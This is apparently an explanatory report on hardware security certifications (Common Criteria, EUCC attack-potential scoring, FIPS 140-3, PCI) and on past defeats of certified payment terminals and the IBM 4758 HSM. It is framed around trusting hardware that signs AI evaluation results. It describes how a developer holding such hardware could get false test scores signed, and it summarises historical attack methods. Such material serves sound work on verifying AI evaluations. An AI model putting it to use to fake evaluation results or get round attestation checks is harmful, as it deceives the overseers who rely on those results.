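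Two ratings on a Common Criteria certificate are easy to confuse. The evaluation assurance level (EAL) runs from 1 to 7 and describes a package of evidence. At higher levels, the vendor has to supply more detailed design documents and the laboratory examines them more rigorously. AVA_VAN describes how strong an attacker the laboratory assumes when it searches for vulnerabilities, from "basic" at 1 and 2 to "high" at 5. Each EAL includes a minimum AVA_VAN, but the vendor can choose a higher one.

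EAL4 normally includes AVA_VAN.3, and EAL5 includes AVA_VAN.4. A product with EAL4 and AVA_VAN.5 has therefore been tested against a stronger assumed attacker than an ordinary EAL5 product. Vendors often advertise "EAL4+", where the plus means they have added something to the standard package. The addition could be AVA_VAN.5 or just a procedure for correcting flaws, so a buyer can learn little about resistance to attack from the label alone.

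The EUCC, the European Union's version of Common Criteria, began to apply in February 2025. It rates certificates as "substantial" for AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 and "high" for AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5, so anyone relying on a "high" certificate still has to check which level it contains. AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 are normally available only for types of product with agreed European evaluation methods or an approved protection profile. Smartcards have such methods, and so do hardware devices with security boxes, a category that includes HSMs. Outside Europe, the wider Common Criteria recognition agreement requires its members to accept each other's certificates only up to EAL2, or where a product meets a jointly agreed profile.

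A bank card usually goes through a composite evaluation. One laboratory evaluates the bare chip and writes a report on the attacks it tried and the precautions that software on the chip must take. The laboratory that evaluates the finished card uses this report rather than starting again. It checks that the card's software follows the precautions, then attacks the chip and software together. The chip's certificate does not automatically cover a product that contains the chip. If a manufacturer solders a certified security chip to an AI accelerator's circuit board, the wires between the chip and the accelerator remain untested.

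### PSA Certified and SESIP

PSA Certified is a lighter scheme, mainly for chips in connected devices such as meters and cameras. Arm, the chip designer, founded it with several partners in 2019. It certifies the part of a chip that holds the keys and starts the trusted software. At level 1, the vendor completes a questionnaire and a laboratory reviews the answers. At level 2, a laboratory tests the chip against software attacks. Level 3 adds physical attacks such as side-channel analysis and fault injection.

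SESIP, a method from the industry body GlobalPlatform, adapts Common Criteria to the same market. Level 1 relies on the vendor's own assessment. At level 2 a laboratory also attacks the product without knowledge of its design, and at level 3 the laboratory sees the source code. Level 5, the highest, assumes the same strong attacker as AVA_VAN.5. SESIP also makes it easier to reuse evidence about a component when certifying a product that contains it. You learn little from hearing that a product is certified under either scheme unless you know the level, because the testing can range from a questionnaire to weeks of laboratory attacks.

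### Reading the paperwork for an HSM

On 30 November 2026, NIST was still reviewing two submissions for IBM's 4770-001, a successor to the 4758 and 4765. One was for the card with IBM's CCA software and the other was for the card with its EP11 software. Both programs offer cryptographic services to other computers, but through different commands. A certificate for the card with one program does not cover the card with the other. If an evaluator wrote new software for the card to sign AI test results, neither submission would cover the card with that software.

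Once a module has a certificate, NIST's *Validated Modules* page provides most of what a buyer needs to interpret it. The buyer should check these points:

- The certificate's status should be active, rather than historical or revoked.
- The hardware part number and the software version on the certificate should match the product on offer. The certified module may be only one component of that product, in which case the rest has no certificate.
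- The ratings can differ by area. Apple's entry for its Secure Key Store on the list of modules in process bears the label "SL2/PHY3", meaning level 2 overall and level 3 for physical security. The overall level is the lowest that the module achieved in any area, so it can understate the strength of the casing.
- The security policy describes the approved mode, meaning the settings and algorithms that the certificate covers. NIST has not tested algorithms listed as "other".
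- NIST does not verify the vendor's description of the module. The standard has no requirements about the supply chain either, so nobody in the programme assesses who owns the supplier or whether it is reliable.

Two certificates from different vendors can also rest on tests of one design. NIST allows a company to put its own name on another manufacturer's certified module and change the colours, provided that a laboratory confirms the two are otherwise the same. NIST added guidance in September 2025 on when laboratories may reuse evidence from physical tests, according to its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*.

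When an HSM has a Common Criteria certificate, the assumptions in its security target matter as much as the ratings. Many vendors follow EN 419221-5, a European protection profile for HSMs that create electronic signatures and seals. It requires EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, so the laboratory assumes a strong attacker. The profile covers how the HSM generates, stores and uses keys, controls access to them, and detects and responds to tampering.

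But the profile also assumes that the HSM is in a protected place that only authorised administrators can reach, that these administrators are trustworthy and trained, and that someone inspects the device for tampering. The software that sends data to the HSM must send the right data, because the HSM cannot check whether a document should be signed.

These assumptions are reasonable for a company that issues electronic signatures under supervision. But if an AI developer keeps the HSM, the developer appoints the administrators and runs the software that supplies the test results, so it could get a false score signed without touching the casing. The AVA_VAN.5 rating would still be accurate, but it would not cover the developer's easiest way to cheat. An evaluator could restore some of the protection by appointing the administrators and controlling the software that reports the score. The evaluator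 would also need to be able to inspect the HSM.

| Scheme | Attacker assumed | Physical tests | What the certificate leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3, level 3 | Someone who tries to open or probe the module, with no stated budget | Strength of the casing, erasure when a cover opens, temperature and voltage | The supply chain, the product around the module, and any estimate of the cost of an attack |
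| FIPS 140-3, level 4 | The same, but able to break in from any direction or induce faults | Sensors on all sides, reactions to temperature and voltage, protection against faults | The same as for level 3 |
| PCI HSM | Someone for whom a successful attack scores at least 26 points, or 35 to extract a payment key | Penetration, abnormal conditions, emissions | Uses other than payments, and the period after delivery. Some approvals apply only in a controlled environment |
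| Common Criteria and EUCC | From basic to high, according to AVA_VAN | Depend on the security target, and may include the laboratory's own physical attacks | Every threat that the security target assumes away |
| HSM under EN 419221-5 | High, but the administrators are trustworthy | Tamper detection and response, and the laboratory's own attacks | Dishonest administrators, and false data from connected software |
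| PSA Certified, level 3 | Someone capable of substantial software and physical attacks | Side channels and fault injection | The rest of the device around the certified part of the chip |
| SESIP | From basic to high, according to the level | Depend on the level and the vendor's claims | Functions and threats outside the vendor's claims |

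## How is an attacker's effort turned into a pass mark?

A security chip can pass a Common Criteria evaluation even if the laboratory extracts a key from it. The laboratory scores each successful attack by the effort it takes, called its attack potential. The chip fails only if the easiest attack scores too low for the level the vendor claims.

The EU's scheme, the EUCC, has separate scoring rules for security chips and for equipment in a protective casing, such as hardware security modules (HSMs). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the chip rules in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) and the rules for encased equipment in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made version 2 of both documents binding for certifications that begin on or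 after 29 December 2025. The points given here come from the February 2025 text of version 2, but the download page for the chip rules, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists a final text dated 16 December 2025.

Experts set the points by judgement, and a group called JHAS maintains them for chips. According to Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*, the group is industry-led and includes developers, users, laboratories and certification bodies. Its members know the attacks better than almost anyone, but some of them sell the products being scored.

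### The factors and their points

The laboratory scores each attack twice, once for identification, which means devising the attack and showing that it works, and once for exploitation, the repeat on another device. The factors are as follows:

- Elapsed time is how long the attack takes.
- Expertise ranges from a layman to experts in several different fields. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and work the tools from their manuals. An expert can invent or adapt attacks, or run machines that take long experience to master.
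- Knowledge of the target depends on how closely the vendor guards the information that the attack needs. "Restricted" information goes to other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, "sensitive" information stays with particular teams, and "critical" information stays with teams who need it and work in heavily protected premises. Only a few individuals know "critical+" information.
- Samples are the devices that the attacker uses up or measures.
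- Equipment ranges from a soldering iron to the most expensive laboratory machines.
- Open samples, which appear only in the chip rules, are special units that the vendor lends to the laboratory. They may run test software without the usual defences, or hold a key that the laboratory already knows. The points reflect how hard it would be for an attacker to get one.
- Window of opportunity, which appears only in the rules for boxes, is how long the attacker needs access to the device while at risk of detection.

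When an attack has several steps, the laboratory scores it as a whole. It adds up the time, but for expertise, knowledge and equipment it normally takes the highest level that any step requires.

| Factor | Level | Chip: identification | Chip: exploitation | Box: identification | Box: exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Up to a day | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
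| | Up to a week | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| | Up to a month | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 | – | – |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Knowledge | Public | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| | Critical | 6 | 5 | – | – |
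| | Critical+ | 9 | * | – | – |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Chip samples | Under 10 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 | – | – |
| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 | – | – |
| Box samples | Non-functional | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| | Functional, without real keys | – | – | 2 | 2 |
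| | Fully operational | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| Open samples | Public or not needed | 0 | – | – | – |
| | Restricted | 2 | – | – | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – | – | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – | – | – |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| | Easy (under an hour) | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| | Moderate (under a day) | – | – | 2 | 3 |
| | Difficult (a week or more) | – | – | 4 | 5 |

An asterisk means the attack would have no practical use, so the attack counts as High whatever its other points. Several factors also have a "not practical" level with the same effect. A chip's packaging can add up to 2 points for identification and 4 for exploitation if the vendor has included it in the target of evaluation.

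The laboratory adds the two phases together and looks up the total:

| Product resists attackers with this potential | Chip | Box | AVA_VAN level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0–15 | 0–13.5 | None |
| Basic | 16–20 | 14–15.5 | 1 and 2 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21–24 | 16–24.5 | 3 |
| Moderate | 25–30 | 25–34.5 | 4 |
| High | 31 and above | 35 and above | 5 |

A total of 31 is therefore High for a chip but only Moderate for an HSM. The half points come from the box rules, which multiply the points for samples by 1.5 for two units, 2 for three or four, 4 for five to ten, and 5 for more than ten.

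Both tables give the same points for each class of equipment, but they classify some machines differently. The chip rules list a high-end focused ion beam workstation as bespoke, while the box rules list it as specialised, which makes it worth 2 points less in each phase.

### Why there are two scores

The general Common Criteria method gives an attack one score. O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs a group of attack experts at the industry body GlobalPlatform, compares this method with the chip rules in the May slides *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*. The general method awards up to 19 points for time, while the chip rules award up to 6 for time spent on identification and up to 10 for time spent on exploitation.

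ENISA explains the split by what happens after someone publishes an attack. The first attacker may have spent weeks working out exactly when and where to fire a laser at a chip, but the next one can read this in a set of instructions. A bank that has issued millions of cards needs to know how much effort the second attack takes, as well as the first. The rules therefore assume that a different person carries out exploitation, using the first attacker's complete script. ENISA calls this the worst case, since rival criminals may not share what they know. But an AI developer attacking its own machines would have no such rivals, and its staff could share the script with each other.

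The rules add the scores because both phases together make up the complete attack, so a high identification score can offset a low exploitation score. Suppose several experts spend more than a month on a chip, using critical+ information and several bespoke machines, and discover a software flaw. Identification scores 5 + 7 + 9 + 7 = 28. If a proficient person with a card reader can then use the flaw in under an hour, exploitation scores only 2 for expertise and 2 for equipment. The total is 32, which is High, even though anyone with the script and modest skill can now break another chip just as quickly.

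The payment card industry prevents this by setting a minimum for exploitation as well as for the total. In a payment terminal, for example, an attack that extracts a key protecting PINs must score at least 15 points for exploitation. The EUCC bands have no such minimum.

### A worked calculation

In 2015 Hugues Thiebeauld, chief executive of the security company eShard, presented a worked score at a workshop. The attack extracts a complete AES key from a secure element, a type of security chip. AES is a widely used encryption method. The attacker measures the chip's power consumption over many encryptions, predicts how it should vary for each possible value of part of the key, and keeps the value that fits best. The slides by Thiebeauld (2015), in *Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust*, give these points:

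| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

Every entry matches the current chip table. The slide has no row for open samples, but this kind of attack works on the chip as sold, so that factor would add no points. The total is 26, below the mark for High, which was 31 in 2015 and still is. The chip would therefore fail at AVA_VAN.5 but could still pass at AVA_VAN.4.

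Suppose the vendor had published the design. The attacker would do the same work with the same instruments, but the attack would no longer score the 6 points for critical knowledge. Identification would score 11 and the whole attack 20, which is the top of the Basic band. The chip would drop from AVA_VAN.4 to AVA_VAN.2 with no change to its hardware.

To bring the open design back up to 31, its engineers would have to make the attack 11 points harder. For instance, they could make it take over a month to devise (2 more points), require experts in several fields (2) and bespoke equipment in both phases (4), and take up to a month for each repeat (3). An open chip can therefore still reach High, but it needs better physical or logical defences than a secret design with the same rating.

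### Credit for secrecy

There is a reasonable case for these points, because an outsider who lacks the design has to reverse-engineer it, steal it or bribe someone, all of which take effort. ENISA also requires a site audit to check how well the vendor protects sensitive and critical information, so a vendor cannot earn the points just by marking its files "confidential". The box rules also require the laboratory to explain why an attacker could not use extra time and skill to make up for lacking the critical information.

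But when a design relies on secrecy, one leaked document can weaken every copy. In the worked example, a leak could take the secure element from 26 points to 20 for every unit in use. The attackers who matter most for AI safety checks may already have the document, because a state can put pressure on a supplier, and an AI developer that designs its own accelerators would have written the document itself.

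Secrecy can also improve the rating through the points for open samples. The laboratory calculates the score both with and without such samples and usually takes the lower one. But the attack counts as "not practical", and therefore as High, if it requires an open sample, the samples are not public, and the vendor formally declares that users in the field cannot reach the function the sample exposed. An AI developer that made its own chips would have these samples.

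Publishing a design can make hardware stronger, because outside reviewers find mistakes that the vendor can then correct. The tables give no points for this, so it can raise the score only if it leaves fewer easy attacks for the laboratory to find. Rival states or companies would want to examine a device's design before trusting its reports about each other's AI systems, so publication is likely to be required. A buyer who compared an open device with a closed one by their AVA_VAN levels would then underrate the open one. A fair comparison leaves out the points for knowledge of the design, but buyers usually can't see those points, because the laboratory records its calculation in an evaluation technical report that vendors do not normally publish.

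Secrecy makes less difference for an HSM because the highest knowledge level, "sensitive", adds only 3 points for identification. Under the box rules, the same AES attack uses one functional unit for practice and one fully operational unit as the target. Identification scores 3 for time, 2 for expertise, 3 for knowledge, 2 for the sample and 3 for equipment, for a total of 13. Exploitation scores 2, 1, 0, 4 and 4 for the same factors, for a total of 11. The combined score is 24, or 21 if the design were published, and both scores are rated Enhanced-Basic.

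### When the attacker owns the device

The calculation for the HSM included no points for window of opportunity, because an owner can work on the device for as long as it likes without fear of discovery. An intruder in somebody else's data centre who needed most of a day with the device would add 3 points for exploitation, raising the total to 27, which is Moderate. The same attack is therefore rated one band lower when the owner carries it out. A device can receive up to 9 points from this factor over the two phases, and an evaluator who distrusts the owner should subtract all of them.

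The points for samples can mislead in the same way. An attack on a box that uses up more than ten fully operational units in each phase scores 4 × 5 = 20 points per phase. The total of 40 exceeds the mark for High before the laboratory has considered time or skill. ENISA requires the laboratory to justify using so many units, and expects one or two for payment terminals. Having to ruin two dozen HSMs would deter most thieves, but it might not deter a developer whose data centres hold thousands.

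An attack on a chip counts as "not practical" if it needs too many samples relative to the number made, n. The limit for identification is the lower of n/(1 + (log n)²) and 2,000, and the limit for exploitation is the lower of n/(1 + (log n)³) and 500. If the vendor makes 20,000 chips, the limits are 1,025 and 248. These limits are sensible for a criminal who has to buy or steal bank cards, but they could be wrong for an AI accelerator, because one customer might own a large share of those made.

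### Three months of testing

A pass at AVA_VAN.5 means that the laboratory found no attack below 31 points in the time it had. ENISA estimates that testing a new chip from scratch takes about three person-months, after the laboratory has analysed the design for possible vulnerabilities, and that testing a finished product built on a certified chip takes one to three. Laboratories can depart from this guidance if they justify doing so to the certification body. Several engineers can do three person-months of work in a few weeks, whereas an AI developer might have the device for five years and could assign a larger team to attack it.

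Laboratories extrapolate to allow for slower attacks. An evaluator who has recovered part of a key can estimate how long the rest would take, and award the points for an attack of more than four months without spending four months on it. ENISA allows this only where measurements, not intuition or a lucky success, show how the time grows. If the vendor disputes the estimate, the laboratory must run further tests on top of the planned workload.

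Extrapolation can therefore lower a chip's apparent strength as well as raise it, since it lets a laboratory count an attack that it never finished. But it works only for attacks that the laboratory has begun to understand, so it can't account for a flaw that nobody thought to look for. The scale also has a ceiling, so five months and two years earn the same 16 points over the two phases, although a state may be willing to spend two years. Beyond that, a laboratory can call the attack "not practical". ENISA suggests three to five years as a general figure but prefers to decide case by case. For example, an attack that takes a week is useless if a card's key stops working a few days after its owner reports the loss, but a year may be worth it for a key that works throughout the system.

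Laboratories often estimate how much effort exploitation would take instead of carrying it out. The vendor can challenge any of the points before certification. If the vendor and the laboratory cannot agree, the certification body decides.

### When every device shares a key

Some systems store the same master key in every device. If the first attack reveals that key, the attacker can include it in the script, and the next person has nothing left to extract. ENISA therefore gives no exploitation points. If the AES key in the worked example had been a shared master key, the score would have been 17 (Basic) instead of 26 (Moderate). If the design had also been published, the score would have been 11, too low for any rating.

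This rule rewards a vendor for giving every device its own key, as makers of trusted execution environments (TEEs) generally do. O'Donoghue points out that losing one such key compromises only one device, unless the attacker finds an easy way to recover the others. The score covers a single repeat of the attack and does not measure how much less effort the hundredth would take, so the economics of attacking a whole fleet need a separate calculation.

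O'Donoghue has broader doubts about using the chip rules for TEEs. The rules were written for smartcards, which have simple software and are hard to update, so physical attacks are the main threat. A processor with a TEE runs far more code, receives regular patches, and may be open to attack over a network. The number of samples and the difficulty of removing the packaging matter little in a remote attack. Laboratories use the method anyway because few accepted alternatives exist. TEEs are the leading candidates for running AI tests, but a High rating under these rules would be weaker evidence of security for a TEE than for a bank card.

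### Can points be converted into money?

The EUCC's closest equivalent to a price list is its classification of equipment. As a guide, ENISA counts tools that cost up to 10,000 euros as standard, tools between 10,000 and 200,000 euros as specialised, and more expensive tools as bespoke. Above 200,000 euros, a higher price no longer raises the score. ENISA adds that these are purchase prices and "not the cost of an attack". Attackers can rent equipment, in which case a laboratory may reconsider whether a machine is bespoke. Ross Anderson puts the cost of using a focused ion beam workstation at about a hundred dollars an hour, so an attack can cost far less than the machine it requires.

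A rough costing of the AES attack shows why points are hard to convert into money. If skilled labour costs 1,000 euros a day (an assumed figure), a month of expert work costs about 20,000 euros. The specialised equipment costs between 10,000 and 200,000 euros. Devising the attack would therefore cost between 30,000 and 220,000 euros, plus the price of the critical design information, which has no market rate. Repeating it would take a day's work, or about 1,000 euros, if the attacker still had the equipment. This repeat stage, exploitation, accounts for 9 of the 26 points, about a third, but at most a thirtieth of the money. Four of those 9 points are for equipment, because the rules assume that a different attacker has to obtain it again.

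Two attacks with the same score can also cost very different amounts. An expert attacking a published design might need up to a month to devise the method and up to a day to repeat it, using a bespoke machine both times. That attack scores 3 + 5 + 5 for identification and 3 + 4 + 6 for exploitation, also 26 in total. It requires no secret documents but does require a machine worth more than 200,000 euros, whereas the first attacker needs the documents but could manage with instruments worth 10,000 euros.

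No formula could easily convert an attack's points into its cost, because each added point reflects a multiplication of time or price, while the attacker's total cost is the sum of labour, equipment and devices. For an attack on a chip, going from a day's work to a week's multiplies the time by about five and adds one point. Going from a 10,000-euro tool to a 200,000-euro tool multiplies the price by twenty and adds two points.

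PCI's card-payment rules also set their pass marks in points, which laboratories calculate from a separate PCI table. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022) covers the terminals in which customers enter their PINs. The marks in version 6.1 depend on what the attacker would gain:

| Attack on a payment terminal | Minimum total | Minimum for exploitation |
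|---|---|---|
| Extracting keys that protect PINs, by penetrating the device | 35 | 15 |
| Extracting keys that protect account data, by penetrating the device | 26 | 13 |
| Planting a bug in the PIN keypad | 26 | 13 |
| Tampering with the chip-card reader | 20 | 10 |
| Changing the on-screen prompts to trick customers into revealing PINs | 18 | 9 |
| Reading account data from a magnetic stripe or contactless card | 16 | 8 |

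The PCI Security Standards Council has since published version 7.0. The pass marks in version 6.1 reflect the industry's view that PIN keys should be much harder to steal than magnetic-stripe data, but they don't express the difference in dollars. An older Visa rule for payment terminals did use a dollar figure, $25,000. Neither the EUCC tables nor PCI's requirements provide a way to convert between points and money.

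Someone who claims that a device "costs more than X to break" is therefore making a claim that no certificate contains, and would need to specify at least the following:

- The sum could be for one device or for the whole design. PCI states the mark for PIN keypads "per device", but if all devices share a master key, breaking one breaks the design.
- It could be the cost of the first attack or of a repeat. In the AES example the first costs at least thirty times as much.
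- The claim needs a date. Equipment gets cheaper, and once a certification body decides that a new technique has become established, laboratories stop giving points for the work of inventing it. O'Donoghue also lists AI agents as a new topic in judging how long it takes to find a software flaw. Thiebeauld told his audience that a certificate is valid only on the day of issue.
- The starting point matters too. An attacker may already own the machines, the design documents and a supply of devices to practise on.
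- The result of the attack has to be clear, because reading a key, forging one signature and switching off an alarm can all have different prices.

A usable claim might be that, in October 2026, a person with full instructions and the necessary equipment would have to spend more than 50,000 euros to extract the signing key from one more unit of a given model. An evaluator could try to disprove that claim. A rating of "high attack potential" does not include such a figure.

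## How were certified payment terminals and security modules defeated?

Visa once required that an attack on a device in which customers enter their PINs cost at least $25,000. In 2008, three Cambridge researchers tested that figure on two approved models of shop terminal and bugged both with a paperclip, a needle and some wire.

### Visa's 25,000-dollar rule

Visa's *Retirement of Pre-PCI Attended POS PIN Entry Devices* (2010) says that every new terminal at a staffed till had to pass an independent test from January 2004. The Register's *The ATM keypad as security portcullis* (2004) describes the parallel programme for cash machines. A laboratory opened the device, examined how the vendor made it and attacked it as a criminal might. This took about four weeks if the product essentially complied.

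Some of the requirements were strict. One vendor had to redesign the keys of its cash-machine keypad to remove gaps where a thief could hide a bug. The rules even covered an attack in which someone stole a keypad and used computer-controlled mechanical fingers to try every possible PIN. But a manager at InfoGard, one of the three laboratories that Visa had approved, told The Register that there was "no absolute security".

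For bugs, a terminal had to meet only one of four alternatives, which Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, in *Thinking Inside the Box*, list as follows:

- Defeating the tamper detection would cost more than 25,000 dollars per terminal.
- The insertion of a PIN-stealing bug would be detected.
- Inserting the bug would take more than ten hours.
- Inserting the bug would cost more than 25,000 dollars.

The PCI rules for card payments at first kept both the $25,000 and ten-hour figures, according to *Typical Attack Techniques for Compromising Point of Sale PIN Entry Devices* (Bowles, Cuthbert and Stewart, 2005).

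### The test with a paperclip

Drimer and his co-authors chose two of the most widely used terminals in the UK, the Ingenico i3300 and VeriFone's Dione Xtreme. They bought two of each online for under 20 dollars apiece, took one of each apart to study the design, and attacked the other.

Most of the defences worked, and both terminals protected their own cryptographic keys fairly well. The Ingenico had a switch that detected opening, alarm contacts under the keypad, a sensor mesh across one full layer of the circuit board and a second mesh around its potted processor. The Dione had no protection against drilling from behind, but its vendor had potted the processor and keypad together, which made keystrokes harder to intercept.

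The weak point was the data line between the terminal and the customer's bank card. During a purchase, the card sent the terminal its details, including a copy of its magnetic-strip data, and the terminal sent the card the PIN to check. Neither message was encrypted. A criminal who recorded both could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash abroad, or from British cash machines that still accepted the strip.

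The researchers reached this line through a compartment that the vendor had provided for optional extra cards on the Ingenico, and through the back of the case on the Dione. Attaching the tap took minutes with practice. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, the project page by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, puts the cost of the recording equipment at a couple of hundred pounds, which was roughly 400 dollars at the time and about a sixtieth of Visa's figure. A recorder small enough to fit in the Ingenico's compartment could store thousands of transactions, and a customer could not see it even while holding the terminal.

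The researchers then repeated the attack in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight*, with the owner's consent. They captured a journalist's card details and PIN, and the terminal's tamper detection did not react.

### Why the evaluations missed the data line

The banks had also contributed to the problem by issuing cheap cards that could not decrypt a PIN, saving perhaps a dollar on each of 70 million accounts. The terminals therefore had to send the PIN to the card unencrypted, and a laboratory that examined only the terminal would not have seen how much depended on the wire that carried it. Someone who helped design a closely related product told Drimer and colleagues that its individual modules met or exceeded the industry's best practice, but that nobody had told the designers how their module fitted into the security of the whole system. The core specifications for the card system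 ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 pages on testing, and no single document explained which parts relied on which.

Test laboratories knew about this general type of weakness. In 2005, Bowles and colleagues at a Canadian payment laboratory advised vendors to avoid removable covers because a cover can hide a cut in the case. But their paper dealt with magnetic-strip payments and left out attacks on smartcards. They noted that terminals often sent PINs to smartcards unencrypted, since a smartcard was so hard to copy that the PIN's secrecy mattered less. That reasoning fails if the same PIN also works with a magnetic-strip copy of the card.

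Drimer and colleagues doubt that any cheap, compact terminal could have met the requirements. They describe another attack, which they had not built, in which a thin circuit inside the card slot, between the card and the reader's contacts, would bypass every alarm in the terminal. If they are right, the laboratories had an impossible task, and the remedy was to encrypt the PIN rather than strengthen the casing. But in 8 of the 15 cards they examined, the list of supported PIN-checking methods was unsigned, so an attacker who could alter the messages could still make the terminal send the PIN unencrypted.

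### What certificates the terminals held

Visa had approved both terminals. APACS, the British banks' payments association, had also approved the Ingenico as a "Common Criteria evaluated" device. The protection profile behind that approval required the terminal to detect, or respond automatically to, any PIN-tapping device added to it or its card reader. The requirement that the Ingenico had supposedly met therefore covered the data line.

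An evaluated device was not necessarily certified. GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for Common Criteria in the UK, told the researchers that no certification body had certified the Ingenico device. APACS had approved it based on a confidential report from a laboratory that APACS refused to name. Certified products appear on a public list, and their evaluation reports must also be public. *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009) reports that the list still contained no PIN entry devices in November 2009.

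Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, explain why the missing step matters. A government body cannot revoke a careless laboratory's licence if nobody will say which laboratory did the work. GCHQ objected only to false claims of certification, so APACS could go on using the Common Criteria name. People who relied on the distinction also missed it. One of the researchers saw banking experts tell a court that a terminal was "certified".

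### How the certifiers and vendors replied

The researchers sent a draft to Visa, APACS, GCHQ and both vendors in November 2007. When they later asked where the evaluation had gone wrong, APACS answered, "The evaluation process did not fail." In its view, the devices had met the level of protection set in the criteria. It did not withdraw the approval or the terminals, which it described as "end-of-life" products no longer available for new deployments. The researchers found that Barclaycard was still offering the Ingenico terminal as standard.

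VeriFone (2008) replied that the Dione had passed the Visa specification then in force, which had since been revised twice, and that the test report was confidential. Ingenico did not answer the researchers, but told IT Pro that the method needed specialist knowledge and would not work on a large scale (*Chip and PIN terminals hacked*). Visa responded in a letter dated 26 February 2008, the day of the broadcast, although the 2009 article says it did not. In the letter, Dunn (2008), a senior vice president for fraud management, wrote that the paper contained nothing new to Visa about the terminals' security. Dunn's main complaint was that the "work factor", or total effort, was unclear.

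This complaint has some merit, because the price of the equipment excludes the skilled labour needed to devise the attack. But three of Visa's four alternatives concern the cost, time or risk of bugging a terminal, and the price in the fourth is per terminal. Even if devising the tap had cost 25,000 dollars in wages, bugging each further terminal would have taken only minutes.

APACS also argued that such attacks would not pay, since criminals had simpler methods and fraud monitoring would soon expose a bugged terminal. It knew of some tampering in the UK, but not of the type described in the paper. But Murdoch and colleagues say that criminals were already making similar attacks on the i3300 before the paper came out. Other cases also count against the economic argument. In October 2008 the police exposed a gang that had put mobile-phone modules into terminals during or soon after manufacture,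 and Drimer and colleagues cite a conviction for a £2 million fraud that involved tampering with terminals.

APACS also pointed out that the researchers' method did not seem to require defeating the tamper-proofing at all. Drimer and colleagues conclude that neither terminal met any of Visa's four alternatives. This is clear for the Dione, because its circuit board had exposed contacts for bypassing the alarm. The Ingenico's alarm was much better. On a literal reading, the Ingenico might have met the first alternative, because its alarm could have been expensive to defeat, even though an attacker did not need to defeat it. A cost threshold for AI hardware would have the same loophole if it were based on the cost of attacking the sensors instead of the cost of the cheapest way to get the secret.

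Visa eventually gave shops until 31 December 2014 to replace staffed terminals that predated the PCI specifications. The two models were probably in that group. If so, shops could have kept using them for almost seven years after the broadcast.

### Sound casing, faulty software

The flaws that Anderson's group found in the IBM 4758 hardware security module (HSM) were in the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the banking program that most of its users ran.

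CCA was supposed to ensure that no single employee could learn a bank's most sensitive keys. Banks encrypted with triple-DES, whose 112-bit keys consist of two 56-bit halves. For compatibility with older equipment, the module also accepted single 56-bit keys, which are short enough to find by trying every possibility. Murdoch and colleagues explain that CCA did not bind the two halves of a key together. An insider could therefore create a key that the module accepted as full-strength but that took at most about 2⁵⁷ guesses to break instead of 2¹¹². The insider could then have the module export its other keys encrypted under that key.

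Bond and Clayton (2001), in *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, list what this required:

- about 20 minutes of uninterrupted access to the module
- one employee's permission to combine parts of keys
- a standard circuit board costing 995 dollars
- about two days of computing.

The attack yielded every DES and triple-DES key that CCA held. In a later paper, *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, Clayton and Bond report collecting the data in a single 10-minute session. They had to finish the computing within a few days, before the bank's intrusion detection systems exposed them. It mattered that one person's permission was enough, because an attacker at a real bank could not have counted on a second employee to help, whereas an AI developer that owned the module would employ both people.

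The 4758's FIPS 140-1 level 4 certificate covered the hardware and the core software but not CCA, and none of the certified parts failed. But the banks had bought the module to enforce rules about who could use which key, and CCA enforced those rules.

Including CCA in the certificate might not have helped. Bond and Clayton trace the attack entirely to faults in the specification, so a laboratory that checked whether the program followed its specification could have passed the program. In February 2002, IBM released a corrected version that separated the jobs of entering a key and checking it. Customers who wanted to upgrade for other reasons could switch the corrections off in the settings. An outsider would therefore have needed to know a module's settings as well as its version number to tell whether it was safe.

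Most other modules were worse, according to *Tamper Resistance*. Many of the flaws came from keeping modules compatible with earlier devices, and Visa sometimes required new operations that introduced vulnerabilities across the whole fleet. Some vendors now keep a clean internal set of commands and put the industry's required commands in a separate layer, but the software between the two must then guard against every harmful combination of commands. Anderson reports that many banks buy expensive HSMs for formal compliance and protect the HSMs with other access controls.

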